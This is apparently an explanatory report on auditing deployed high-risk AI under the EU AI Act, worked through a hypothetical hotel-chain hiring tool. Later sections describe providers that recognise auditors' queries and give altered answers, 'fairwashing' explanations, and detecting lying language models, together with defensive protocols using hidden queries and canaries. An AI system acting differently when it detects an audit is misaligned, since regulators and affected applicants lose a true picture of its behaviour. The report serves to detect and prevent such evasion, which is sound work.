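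Entries on systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even those entries omit the description of data and logic, the instructions for use and the summary of the impact assessment. Providers of critical infrastructure systems register them at national level, and Annex I products need no entry unless they also fall under Annex III. The public will therefore see least about some of the systems with the greatest power over people. Details that would help someone evade a police system should not be published, but that does not justify omitting them from a section the public cannot read.

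The Omnibus shortened the registration entry for an Annex III system that its provider considers not to be high-risk. It limited the entry to the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the Article 6 condition on which the provider relies, removing the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is available. If a company registers a CV filter as a "narrow procedural task", for example, a journalist can see that claim but not the reasoning behind it, which only authorities can request. The change seems to save companies little work, since they must write down the full assessment anyway.

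The AI Act gives researchers and journalists no general right to inspect a system, its documentation or its logs beyond what is in the database. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms for certain purposes. Someone investigating a hiring tool has to rely on a company's cooperation, on what applicants can obtain about themselves, or on freedom-of-information law if the employer is a public body.

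### Trade secrets

Companies are likely to resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect such information, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. When a police or migration authority has developed a system itself, the technical documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it.

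These rules limit what an authority may do with a software company's secrets, but they do not entitle the company to withhold them from the authority. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find a similar arrangement in the rules for general-purpose models, under which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. This is a sensible compromise in principle, because an inspector can examine training data that the company would never publish. But the company can still dispute whether each item is strictly necessary, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that secrecy claims would make enforcement harder despite Article 78.

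Article 78 does not settle what a company must tell the person it has scored. The closest authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a GDPR case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and otherwise invoked its trade secrets. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

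That court appointed an expert, who thought the company should give the woman it had scored the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

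The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It could not refuse to explain a system because the system was complex.

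If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national provisions, such as one in Austria, that generally deny access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

For applicant 48213, a useful explanation might be that two more years of relevant experience would have raised her score from 61 to 66, above the cutoff of 65. She would first have to show that this GDPR right applies, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a recruiter opened her application for nine seconds. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it. That should help her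 if the recruiter nearly always follows the tool. Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it is not yet clear whether courts will treat trade secrets the same way under that article as under the GDPR.

The explanation would help her contest the rejection, but she could not verify it without knowing how the tool scored others. The expert's list of scores was meant to solve this problem. Such a list contains information about other people, so often only an authority or a court will be able to make the full comparison.

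### The authorities now in place

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states. In each country, a market surveillance authority serves as the single contact point. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Twelve had partly completed the process, for example by appointing one of the two or proposing a law, and six had designated neither.

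By contrast, an undated note from the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, reports that every state complied and that the EU's initial list contains about 2,000 authorities. The list probably includes many existing bodies that supervise ordinary products. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how many authorities are ready to examine a hiring tool, and the lower counts are better.

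Every state had named its fundamental rights bodies by June, but in the six states without a market surveillance authority, an equality body would have had nowhere to send a request under the amended Article 77. The duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027, but a new authority needs time to recruit people who can read a test report and question the engineers who wrote it.

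## What an audit of a deployed system examines

Suppose that in September 2029 a hotel chain hires an outside auditor to examine its use of the hiring tool. From April to June, the tool scored 1,000 applicants, and the chain invited 260 of them to an interview. The chain negotiated a contract with the software company that gives it access to the technical documentation and a test copy of the tool. The auditor should start soon, because a chain that keeps its logs for only six months may begin deleting the April entries in October.

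### Why tests before release are not enough

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives several reasons to examine a system again once it is in use, even if the developer reported its pre-sale tests honestly. Tests before release usually look at a model on its own, but a failure can also come from the way a company collects data or connects the model to other software. Conditions also change after release, partly because people respond to the system. For example, applicants might learn online which phrases earn a high score. Competition also encourages companies to release products quickly and focus on well-known benchmarks, which they can game, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

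This is a position paper with no new experiments, but its main point is hard to dispute in the case of the hiring tool. The software company could not have tested the tool on people who had not yet applied, or with a cutoff the chain had not yet chosen.

Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to be continuous. A company would set a limit, such as how far the invitation rates of two groups may differ, and keep estimating the risk that the system has crossed it. An audit covering only April to June would miss a fault introduced by an update in July. Someone must still choose the limit, and the paper treats the lack of agreed specifications as one of the main obstacles.

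### Two published checklists

The auditor does not have to invent the questions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) includes a framework of about sixty, each tied to a risk. For example, if nobody can trace why developers made a design choice, the organisation cannot explain it later, so the auditor asks whether they recorded their reasons. The questions fall into four groups:

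- governance and accountability, such as who is responsible for the algorithm and what the organisation has agreed with its suppliers
- model and data, such as whether the data represent the people the algorithm will assess
- privacy, mostly compliance with the GDPR
- IT general controls, the ordinary safeguards of any computer system, such as access rights and backups

The framework's fifth perspective, ethics, consists of seven principles, one of which is that people can check the algorithm's decisions. The Court has no separate questions for ethics and links these principles to questions in the other groups.

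The Netherlands Court of Audit tested the framework on three algorithms, ranging from a simple decision tree to facial recognition. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* (Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst et al.) reports that the questions on model and data were the hardest to develop, because most of the innovation happens there. A few questions suit only public bodies. Many others are about whether a document or safeguard exists, and the auditor still has to judge how good it is.

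The second checklist, in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), divides the AI Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 parts, and assigns 66 checks to them. Each check is either a control, which covers a procedure or safeguard, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The checklist also records what each check concerns: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

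Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so an auditor who completed them would know that the chain's recruiters can override a score but not whether they notice when one is wrong.

The mapping is useful for planning an audit, but an auditor should not copy its legal references into a report, because several do not match the Act.

| Claim in the mapping | What the Act provides |
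|---|---|
| Article 18 requires providers to keep logs | Article 18 concerns documentation, which providers keep for ten years. Articles 19 and 26(6) concern logs, with a minimum of six months |
| Articles 12 and 17 ensure that people can seek redress | Article 12 concerns logging and Article 17 quality management. Articles 85 and 86 concern complaints and explanations |
| Articles 27 and 40 require systems to meet environmental goals, including energy efficiency | Article 27 requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. Article 40 concerns technical standards |
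| Checks on Article 14 include whether users can give or withhold consent | Article 14 concerns oversight by people whom the deployer assigns, and does not mention consent |

Buscemi and colleagues' checks include an independent ethics committee or officer and tamper-evident logs. The Act requires neither, although they write that their 11 requirements add nothing to its obligations. Both may be good practice, but an auditor would be wrong to call the chain's lack of an ethics committee a breach.

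The one worked example is a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish truck manufacturer. Article 2(2) of the Act, as amended in 2026, leaves the requirements for AI in such vehicles almost entirely to vehicle law. Many entries in the example are instructions, such as to define how long to keep logs, rather than results. The example shows how a company could organise the checks, but not yet how well they find faults.

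Neither checklist puts the work in order or separates what the auditor needs from each company. For the hiring tool, the division would look roughly like this:

| Step | From the software company | From the hotel chain | What a missing record prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix scope and criteria | Intended purpose, instructions for use | Jobs and hotels where it uses the tool | Judging whether a result is acceptable |
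| Identify the version | Release history | List of installations, logs | Matching test reports to the tool in use |
| Compare documents with the tool | Technical documentation, test copy | Current settings | Noticing use outside the tested conditions |
| Reconstruct decisions | Old versions | Logs, applicants' answers | Rerunning a disputed score |
| Test accuracy and group differences | Test results by group | Interview decisions, data on groups | Finding a fault that an average hides |
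| Examine inputs | Description of the test data | Application form, recent answers | Telling a changed tool from changed applicants |
| Check human oversight | Design of the override function | Review times, overrides, workload | Knowing whether reviews have any effect |
| Check security and changes | Approvals of new releases | User accounts, history of settings | Finding out who changed the cutoff |
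| Trace complaints | Investigations and repairs | Complaints, reports to the company | Showing when each company knew of a fault |

### Fixing the scope, the criteria and the version

The Dutch framework begins with seven general questions, including whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns, and whether it advises people or acts without them. The answers determine which of the other questions apply. The auditor also has to decide where the system ends. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues report that, in government bodies, different people use several algorithms at various stages of a process. At the hotel chain, an application passes through an online form, the hiring tool, another company's language model and an email program. An audit of the scoring alone would miss a form that cuts off answers after 2,000 characters.

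Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, recommend mapping this whole chain because it shows who is responsible for each component. In their view, a public body that outsources an algorithm is still responsible for controlling it. Under the AI Act, the hotel chain similarly has its own duties as a deployer, whatever its supplier does.

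The auditor should settle the criteria before looking at any results, because an auditor who chooses them afterwards can pick those that produce the desired answer. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. Both could be right about the same data because they used different definitions of fairness.

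For the hiring tool, the auditor might check invitation rates against equality law, accuracy against the figures in the instructions for use, and the recruiters' work against Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

The auditor next checks which version of the tool the chain has been using. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to describe every form in which the company supplies the system, such as a download or an online interface. Suppose the logs show that version 5.2 scored 900 applicants and version 5.1 scored the other 100, because one hotel runs an installed copy that nobody updated. The auditor then needs separate results for that hotel. If the log entries had no version number, the auditor might miss the old copy and compare all 1,000 scores with test reports on version 5.2.

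A version number is more useful if the company can trace it to a particular training run. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests unique identifiers for data sets and training runs. With these, the auditor could find out which applications the company used to train version 5.2.

### Comparing the documents with the running tool

The auditor can run the software company's own test cases through the test copy and compare the results with the signed test report. If they match, the report probably describes the right tool. The auditor should then rerun the cases with the chain's settings. The technical documentation might describe a screen that highlights the passages that most affect a score, while the chain has switched the highlighting off to make the page load faster. The tool would then match its documentation, but the chain would not be using it as instructed.

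Two of the Court's questions on model and data can expose misleadingly good test results. One concerns target leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose the training data included a field for the interview room, which recruiters filled in only after deciding to invite someone. The model would learn to predict an invitation whenever the field contained a room number. It would score well in tests but badly on new applicants, because the field is still empty for them.

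An audit also examines whether the company kept its training and test data separate. If the same applications appear in both sets, the model may have memorized them. The auditor can check for overlaps only if the company still has the data, but the Act requires the company to keep only a description of it.

### Reconstructing individual decisions

Before sampling the logs, the auditor should compare the number of entries with the number of applications received. If the chain's inbox received 1,012 applications and the tool logged 1,000, twelve are missing from the logs, perhaps because the tool could not open the files and nobody noticed. Every percentage calculated from the logs would leave out these applicants, whom the system may have treated worst.

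The auditor might then choose sixty applications, half of them with scores close to the cutoff of 65, and run each one through the version that originally scored it. A language model can give slightly different answers to the same request, so each application needs several runs. If an applicant who originally scored 64 gets scores from 61 to 68 in these runs, she missed the interview partly by chance.

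This step often depends on both companies having kept the necessary data and software. Suppose the hotel with the old copy deleted its applicants' answers after filling its vacancies. The auditor can confirm that version 5.1 gave one applicant a score of 58, but cannot check whether the answers justified that score. If the software company had deleted version 5.1 instead, the auditor could rerun the answers only on a different version.

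A written retention policy is weak evidence that the records exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that most medium-sized companies have such policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The auditor can test this by naming an application and watching an employee try to find its entry in the logs.

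### Accuracy and differences between groups

According to the instructions for use, the tool's score is within five points of an experienced recruiter's rating for 82% of applicants. To check this, the auditor asks independent recruiters to rate a random sample of 200 applications without seeing the scores. The sample has to include rejected applicants, because the chain has job performance data only for the people it hired. Suppose the tool comes within five points for 152 of the 200, or 76%, which is lower than the stated 82%. With a sample of this size, chance could explain some of the difference.

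The auditor should also break down the tool's agreement with recruiters by group and compare the results with the group figures in the technical documentation. Agreement with recruiters does not prove that the tool is fair, since recruiters may share the prejudices of the people whose ratings trained it. The auditor therefore also compares the share of each group that got an interview.

Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. The chain invited 180 from group A and 80 from group B:

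- group A: 180 ÷ 600 = 30%
- group B: 80 ÷ 400 = 20%
- ratio of the two rates: 20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67

US authorities assess such comparisons with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a rare example of a fairness criterion that regulators have defined. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate. Four-fifths of 30% is 24%, so the chain would have had to invite 96 people from group B to meet the threshold, 16 more than it did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the groups' rates less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

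The ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what caused the gap. Suppose the chain had many openings for receptionists and few for accountants.

| Post | Group A invited | Group B invited | Rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 144 of 360 | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Accountant | 36 of 240 | 48 of 320 | 15% |
| Total | 180 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 30% and 20% |

Here the chain invited both groups at the same rate for each post. The overall gap arose because most of group B applied for the post with fewer openings. The scores would therefore no longer be the obvious explanation, but the auditor might still ask why so many of group B applied for that post, since the chain could have shown its receptionist advertisements mainly to group A.

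If the gap remained within each post, the auditor would look at the scores and the recruiters' decisions separately. Similar scores with different invitation rates would suggest that the gap came from the recruiters' decisions. Lower scores for group B would suggest that it came from the tool, which the auditor could then test by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail associated with the group.

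Even a gap caused by the tool is not automatically unlawful. The four-fifths rule has no legal force in the EU, where equality law sets no fixed ratio. If an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer can defend it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A language requirement might be justified for a receptionist but not for a cleaner. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either. If group B's applicants were much better qualified, equal invitation rates could hide unfairly low scores for that group.

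### Obtaining data on protected traits

The comparison requires the auditor to know which group each applicant belongs to. Age may be on the application form, but a hotel chain normally has no reason to record specially protected data such as ethnic origin, religion or health. It could ask applicants to fill in a separate, voluntary questionnaire, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames avoids that problem but produces errors, and the guesses are sensitive data too.

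Article 4a lets the chain use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also comply with the GDPR and meet the six conditions that the European Union attached:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
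- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the chain documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The chain deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its data protection records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

Under the first condition, the auditor should use pairs of invented applications if they are sufficient, because they require no real person's data. These pairs can show how the tool scores people but not whom the chain's recruiters invited, so they cannot replace the comparison of 1,000 real applicants.

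The ban on access by other parties could exclude an outside auditor. Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers, although an auditor who works under the chain's instructions is arguably not another party. A safer arrangement is for an authorised employee to run the auditor's program on the chain's computers and hand over only the totals, such as 80 invitations among 400 applicants. The auditor then depends on the chain to run the program properly, but can reduce that risk by watching the run and including a test file with known totals.

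The same condition seems to stop the chain from passing the data to the software company, which may be the only one that can fix the tool. The chain could still report the totals and describe the kinds of answer that lose points.

### Inputs that change after release

The auditor found that the tool agreed with recruiters for 76% of applicants instead of the promised 82%. An update may have made the tool worse, or its inputs may have changed, which researchers call data drift.

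Suppose the software company's test report gives 84% agreement for ordinary answers and 60% for answers under fifty words. In its test data, 10% of answers were that short. The chain has since moved its application form to mobile phones, and 35% of its applicants now write fewer than fifty words.

- in the company's tests: 0.90 × 84% + 0.10 × 60% ≈ 82%
- at the chain: 0.65 × 84% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 76%

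The change in applicants' answers would account for the whole drop, even though the tool stayed the same. Since the chain controls the form, it has to fix the problem. It could ask for longer answers or have recruiters read short ones without a score. If group B applied by phone more often than group A, the form might also explain part of any gap between the groups.

To find this out, the auditor needs both the software company's description of its test data and the chain's recent applications. Without the description, the auditor would see many short answers but could not tell whether the company had tested for them.

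### Whether recruiters overrule the tool

To assess human oversight of a hiring tool, an auditor can look for the evidence IAPP lists: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An organisational chart with a recruiter's name next to the tool is weak evidence of oversight. The auditor should also check that a recruiter can still override a score before the rejection email goes out.

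Suppose the logs show nine-second reviews and only six overrides in 1,000 scores. That suggests the recruiters followed the tool, but a low override rate could also mean the tool was usually right. Time on screen is also ambiguous, since a recruiter may have read the answers elsewhere or left the page open while on the phone.

The auditor can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors in a training copy of the tool, where no real applicant is affected. The auditor takes forty old applications, lowers a good score by twenty points in ten of them, and gives all forty to recruiters. Suppose the recruiters correct only two of the ten lowered scores, while colleagues who see the same applications without scores would invite nine of the ten applicants. In that case, the scores influenced the recruiters more than the applicants' answers did.

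Testing recruiters with planted errors suits the purpose of the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes a passage of Article 14 under which human oversight should address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A recruiter who agrees with the tool when it is right does nothing to reduce those risks, so the auditor should concentrate on cases in which the tool is wrong. Recruiters who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual, so even a good result should not outweigh logs that show months of nine-second reviews.

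A bad result could be the fault of either company. The software company may have failed in its design duty under Article 14 if the screen displays the score in large red figures above the answers. The chain may be at fault if it gave a recruiter one afternoon to review 400 applications. To distinguish between these causes, the auditor could repeat the exercise, first giving the recruiter more time and then hiding the score until the recruiter has read the answers.

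Vadlamani and colleagues note that audits of people working with AI lack good benchmarks, and the AI Act does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. An auditor can report that recruiters corrected two out of ten errors, but must therefore justify calling that inadequate.

### Security and changes to the settings

Suppose the chain's settings show that someone raised the cutoff from 60 to 65 on 12 May. The auditor wants to know who did it and why, but nine people share an account called "admin". The Dutch framework includes questions on whether management accounts are generic and whether managers use separate usernames for management tasks and ordinary work. It also covers whether the organisation updates access rights when employees leave or change jobs, and whether it prevents one person from holding incompatible roles. A recruiter who can both change the cutoff and approve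 the change could shape a shortlist without anyone else noticing.

If the chain kept the old settings, the auditor can calculate how many people with scores from 60 to 64 it rejected after 12 May, and how many of them belonged to each group. If the chain overwrote the settings, the auditor may not know that the cutoff changed and could attribute a drop in invitations to version 5.2.

At the software company, the auditor checks whether someone tested and approved each change to the code before release. Under the framework, the auditor also checks whether the organisation makes backups and can restore the algorithm from them. Restoring version 5.1 would show that it can, and would provide the copy needed to reconstruct old scores.

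### From a complaint to a correction

Suppose an applicant complained in April that the tool had ignored her foreign diploma. The auditor traces the complaint from the chain's files to the log entry, then to the chain's report to the software company, the company's investigation and the change record in the technical documentation. The company fixed the fault in version 5.2, but the hotel with the old copy never installed it and kept losing applicants with foreign diplomas until June, although both companies could have considered the case closed.

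The auditor can find other problems by working backwards from each repair in version 5.2 to the complaint, test or incident that led to it. A repair without a recorded reason might be routine maintenance, or it might fix a fault that the company never told its customers about. If the chain had reported the diploma problem by telephone and neither company had made a note, the auditor could not establish when the software company learned of it. If the fault was a serious incident, the reporting deadline depends on that date.

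### Reporting the findings

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe how the Netherlands Court of Audit reaches an opinion. The auditors first use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk. If a control is ineffective, they rate the risk as high unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. They use these ratings to judge whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework. If it does not, they decide how serious a criticism to send to the minister.

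The chain's shared "admin" account is an ineffective control, so the auditor first rates the risk as high. If the tool sends the software company a copy of the settings every night, the auditor can at least reconstruct the changes and might lower the rating to medium. Another auditor might disagree, because the copies do not show who made the changes. The report should therefore give the reason for each rating.

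Ratings of controls are less suitable for reporting the gap between groups A and B, because readers need the counts, the rates for each post, the likely cause and the name of the company that can remove it. The auditor should also distinguish between finding that the tool works properly and being unable to check. For the hotel that deleted its applicants' answers, the auditor can confirm in the report that version 5.1 produced 100 scores, but cannot say whether they were right.

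The AI Act does not require the hotel chain to publish the audit report, but the findings can trigger the chain's duties to suspend the tool and report the risk. These duties make the audit more useful to applicants and also give a cautious employer a reason not to commission one.

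## What theory and experiments show about detecting faults

The hotel chain's auditor found that invitation rates for groups A and B differed by ten percentage points. That figure is exact for the people who applied from April to June, but it is only an estimate of how the chain will treat later applicants, and the auditor needs to know how far off it could be.

### How much a sample can show

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true gap. The calculation starts from the standard error (SE), which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. For two groups with invitation rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is:

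SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The chain invited 30% of 600 applicants from group A and 20% of 400 from group B:

SE = √( 0.30 × 0.70/600 + 0.20 × 0.80/400 ) = √0.00075 ≈ 0.027

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.4 points, on each side of the estimate, so the true gap plausibly lies between 4.6 and 15.4 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but cannot tell whether it is small or large.

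Suppose a smaller chain had only 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and invited them at the same rates. The standard error rises to about 0.087, and the interval runs from minus 7 to 27 points. These data are compatible with a severe disadvantage for group B, no gap, or a small advantage for group B. An auditor could truthfully report that the difference was "not statistically significant", and the chain might wrongly take that as proof of fairness.

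Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many applicants. This is a particular problem for small groups, such as applicants over fifty who write in a second language, because even a large employer may see only a few dozen of them a year. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. An auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons at this standard should expect about one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike, so it helps to choose the comparisons in advance.

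The interval accounts only for chance variation. It does not account for applications missing from the log or wrong guesses about who belongs to which group, and a larger sample does not reduce those errors.

Rare faults need a different calculation. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen applications for a serious error, such as attaching one applicant's score to another's file, and finds none. If the error affects a share p of all applications, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

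p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A tool that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If the tool scores 200,000 people a year, a 0.3% failure rate means 600 of them get the wrong score. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

### Why a result may not last

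Both calculations assume that future applicants resemble the ones in the sample. Suppose the tool fails on every application written in Portuguese, and one application in 1,000 is in Portuguese. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no Portuguese applications, in which case the auditor would find no failures and correctly report a limit of 0.3%. If the chain later opened hotels in Lisbon and a tenth of its applicants wrote in Portuguese, the same tool would fail on 10% of applications, more than thirty times that limit.

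A change to the tool has a similar effect. The 1,000 tests of version 5.2 provide no statistical limit for version 5.3, because retraining a neural network can change its answers in cases that the engineers did not intend to change. The auditor can still reuse the test applications and the recruiters' ratings of them, and running the applications through the new version shows which scores changed. This works less well if the software company has trained the new version on those applications.

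The auditor may not know that a change has happened. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

### When a provider recognises the auditor's questions

So far we have assumed that the auditor receives the same answers as everyone else. Let h(x) be the score that the tool gives a real applicant x, and g(x) the score that the software company returns when the auditor submits the same application. An audit based only on the returned scores measures g, so it supports a conclusion about h only if the two agree. A company that can tell the auditor's queries from real ones can make g look fair without changing h.

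Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta, which owns Facebook and runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner platform, while Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

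Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers a provider must alter to bring a gap within the auditor's limit. Let d be the true gap between two groups in the audit sample, ε the largest gap the auditor will accept, and n the size of the smaller group. Each altered answer moves the gap by at most 1/n, so the provider must alter at least (d − ε) × n answers. If the hotel chain's auditor accepted a gap of up to five points, hiding the excess would take at least 0.05 × 400 = 20 altered answers out of 1,000. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, hiding one percentage point would take at least two altered answers. Manipulation is easiest when the smaller group is very small, and chance also makes the estimate least reliable in that case.

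In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues described "fairwashing", in which a provider supplies explanations that conceal a model's discriminatory behaviour. Such explanations can be hard to refute because several simplified accounts may fit the same decisions, and the provider chooses which one to show. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in 2020 that a provider could also fake fairness by choosing which data to disclose. In 2025, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that auditors can detect manipulated outputs if they have their own knowledge of the correct answers and the provider does not know exactly what the auditors know. These papers show that manipulation is possible but do not establish how often companies do it.

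### Hiding which questions belong to the audit

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits the provider to those answers. The auditor then retrieves only the answers for a random sample of the cases.

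The auditor looks up entries using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the provider's computer runs the same calculation on the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Because the calculation involves every entry, the provider cannot tell which one the auditor wanted. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit with the same number of queries.

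The auditor also needs some "canaries", which are cases whose true answers it already knows, for example because it sent them through the public service earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters a canary's answer, the auditor can see the mismatch. For a provider that alters m of n answers, the probability that at least one of k canaries reveals it is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In the hotel example, with 20 altered answers out of 1,000 and 50 canaries, the auditor would catch the provider 64% of the time if it recognised none of them, and 55% of the time if it recognised one in five.

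The cryptography takes little time. In timing tests, the online part of a retrieval took about a millisecond for a small table and less than four seconds for an eight-gigabyte one. The main extra work for the provider is running its model on more cases than the auditor uses, twice as many in the experiments.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three data sets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS reoffending data and Twitter posts that people had checked for hate speech. They assumed that a provider wanted to hide half of its gap and recognised one canary in five. The table gives four of their seven comparisons, each with 50 canaries.

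| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries roughly doubled the chance of detection, except where that chance was already high. It made little difference on the hate speech data, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of cases.

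These figures probably overstate the protocol's benefit. In each comparison, the provider alters about four times as many answers as in an ordinary audit. One factor of two arises because the candidate set is twice as large, but this does not raise the share of altered answers, on which detection depends. The other comes from assuming that a cautious provider, unable to see the sample, erases its whole gap instead of half. The theorem behind this assumption gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, not the smallest number that could work. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could reduce its gap only to the tolerance, alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and face about the same risk of detection. The protocol's main benefit is that it makes a dishonest provider choose between a higher risk of failing and a higher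 risk of exposure.

The procedure also depends on conditions an auditor may not be able to meet. Someone must have the authority to impose it, and the AI Act does not prescribe it. The candidate set must resemble the people the system assesses in practice, because the provider knows the whole set and could make the system behave well only on that set. A stronger design would let the auditor run encrypted queries directly on the provider's model, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and too hard to adapt to most models for now.

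Canaries are easy to find for the hiring tool because the chain's logs contain scores that the tool gave real applicants before anyone announced an audit. The auditor can resubmit some of those applications and compare the scores. If the tool runs on a language model, its scores may vary between runs, so only differences larger than the usual variation count.

### Three simulated audits

Auditors can also catch altered answers by looking inside the model, but companies often refuse to allow this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits to measure how much this access helps compared with more data or more computing power.

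| Question for the auditor | Models under audit | Data |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

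In each simulation, a small neural network acted as the auditor. The researchers trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on cases it had not seen. They varied its size, which represented computing power, and how much of the audited model it could see. At the lowest level of access, it saw only the final output. The next level added the numerical scores behind that output, and further access added the hidden layers, the intermediate stages through which a neural network turns an input into an output. The researchers repeated each combination of size and access 64 times with different random choices.

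#### Gaps between groups

Data and computing power mattered more for estimating gaps between groups than access to the audited model's internals. With a reasonably large auditor model, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger auditor model cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the audited model's internals by only 1 to 3. This agrees with the formula for the standard error, which depends on the rates and the group sizes, not on how a tool works inside.

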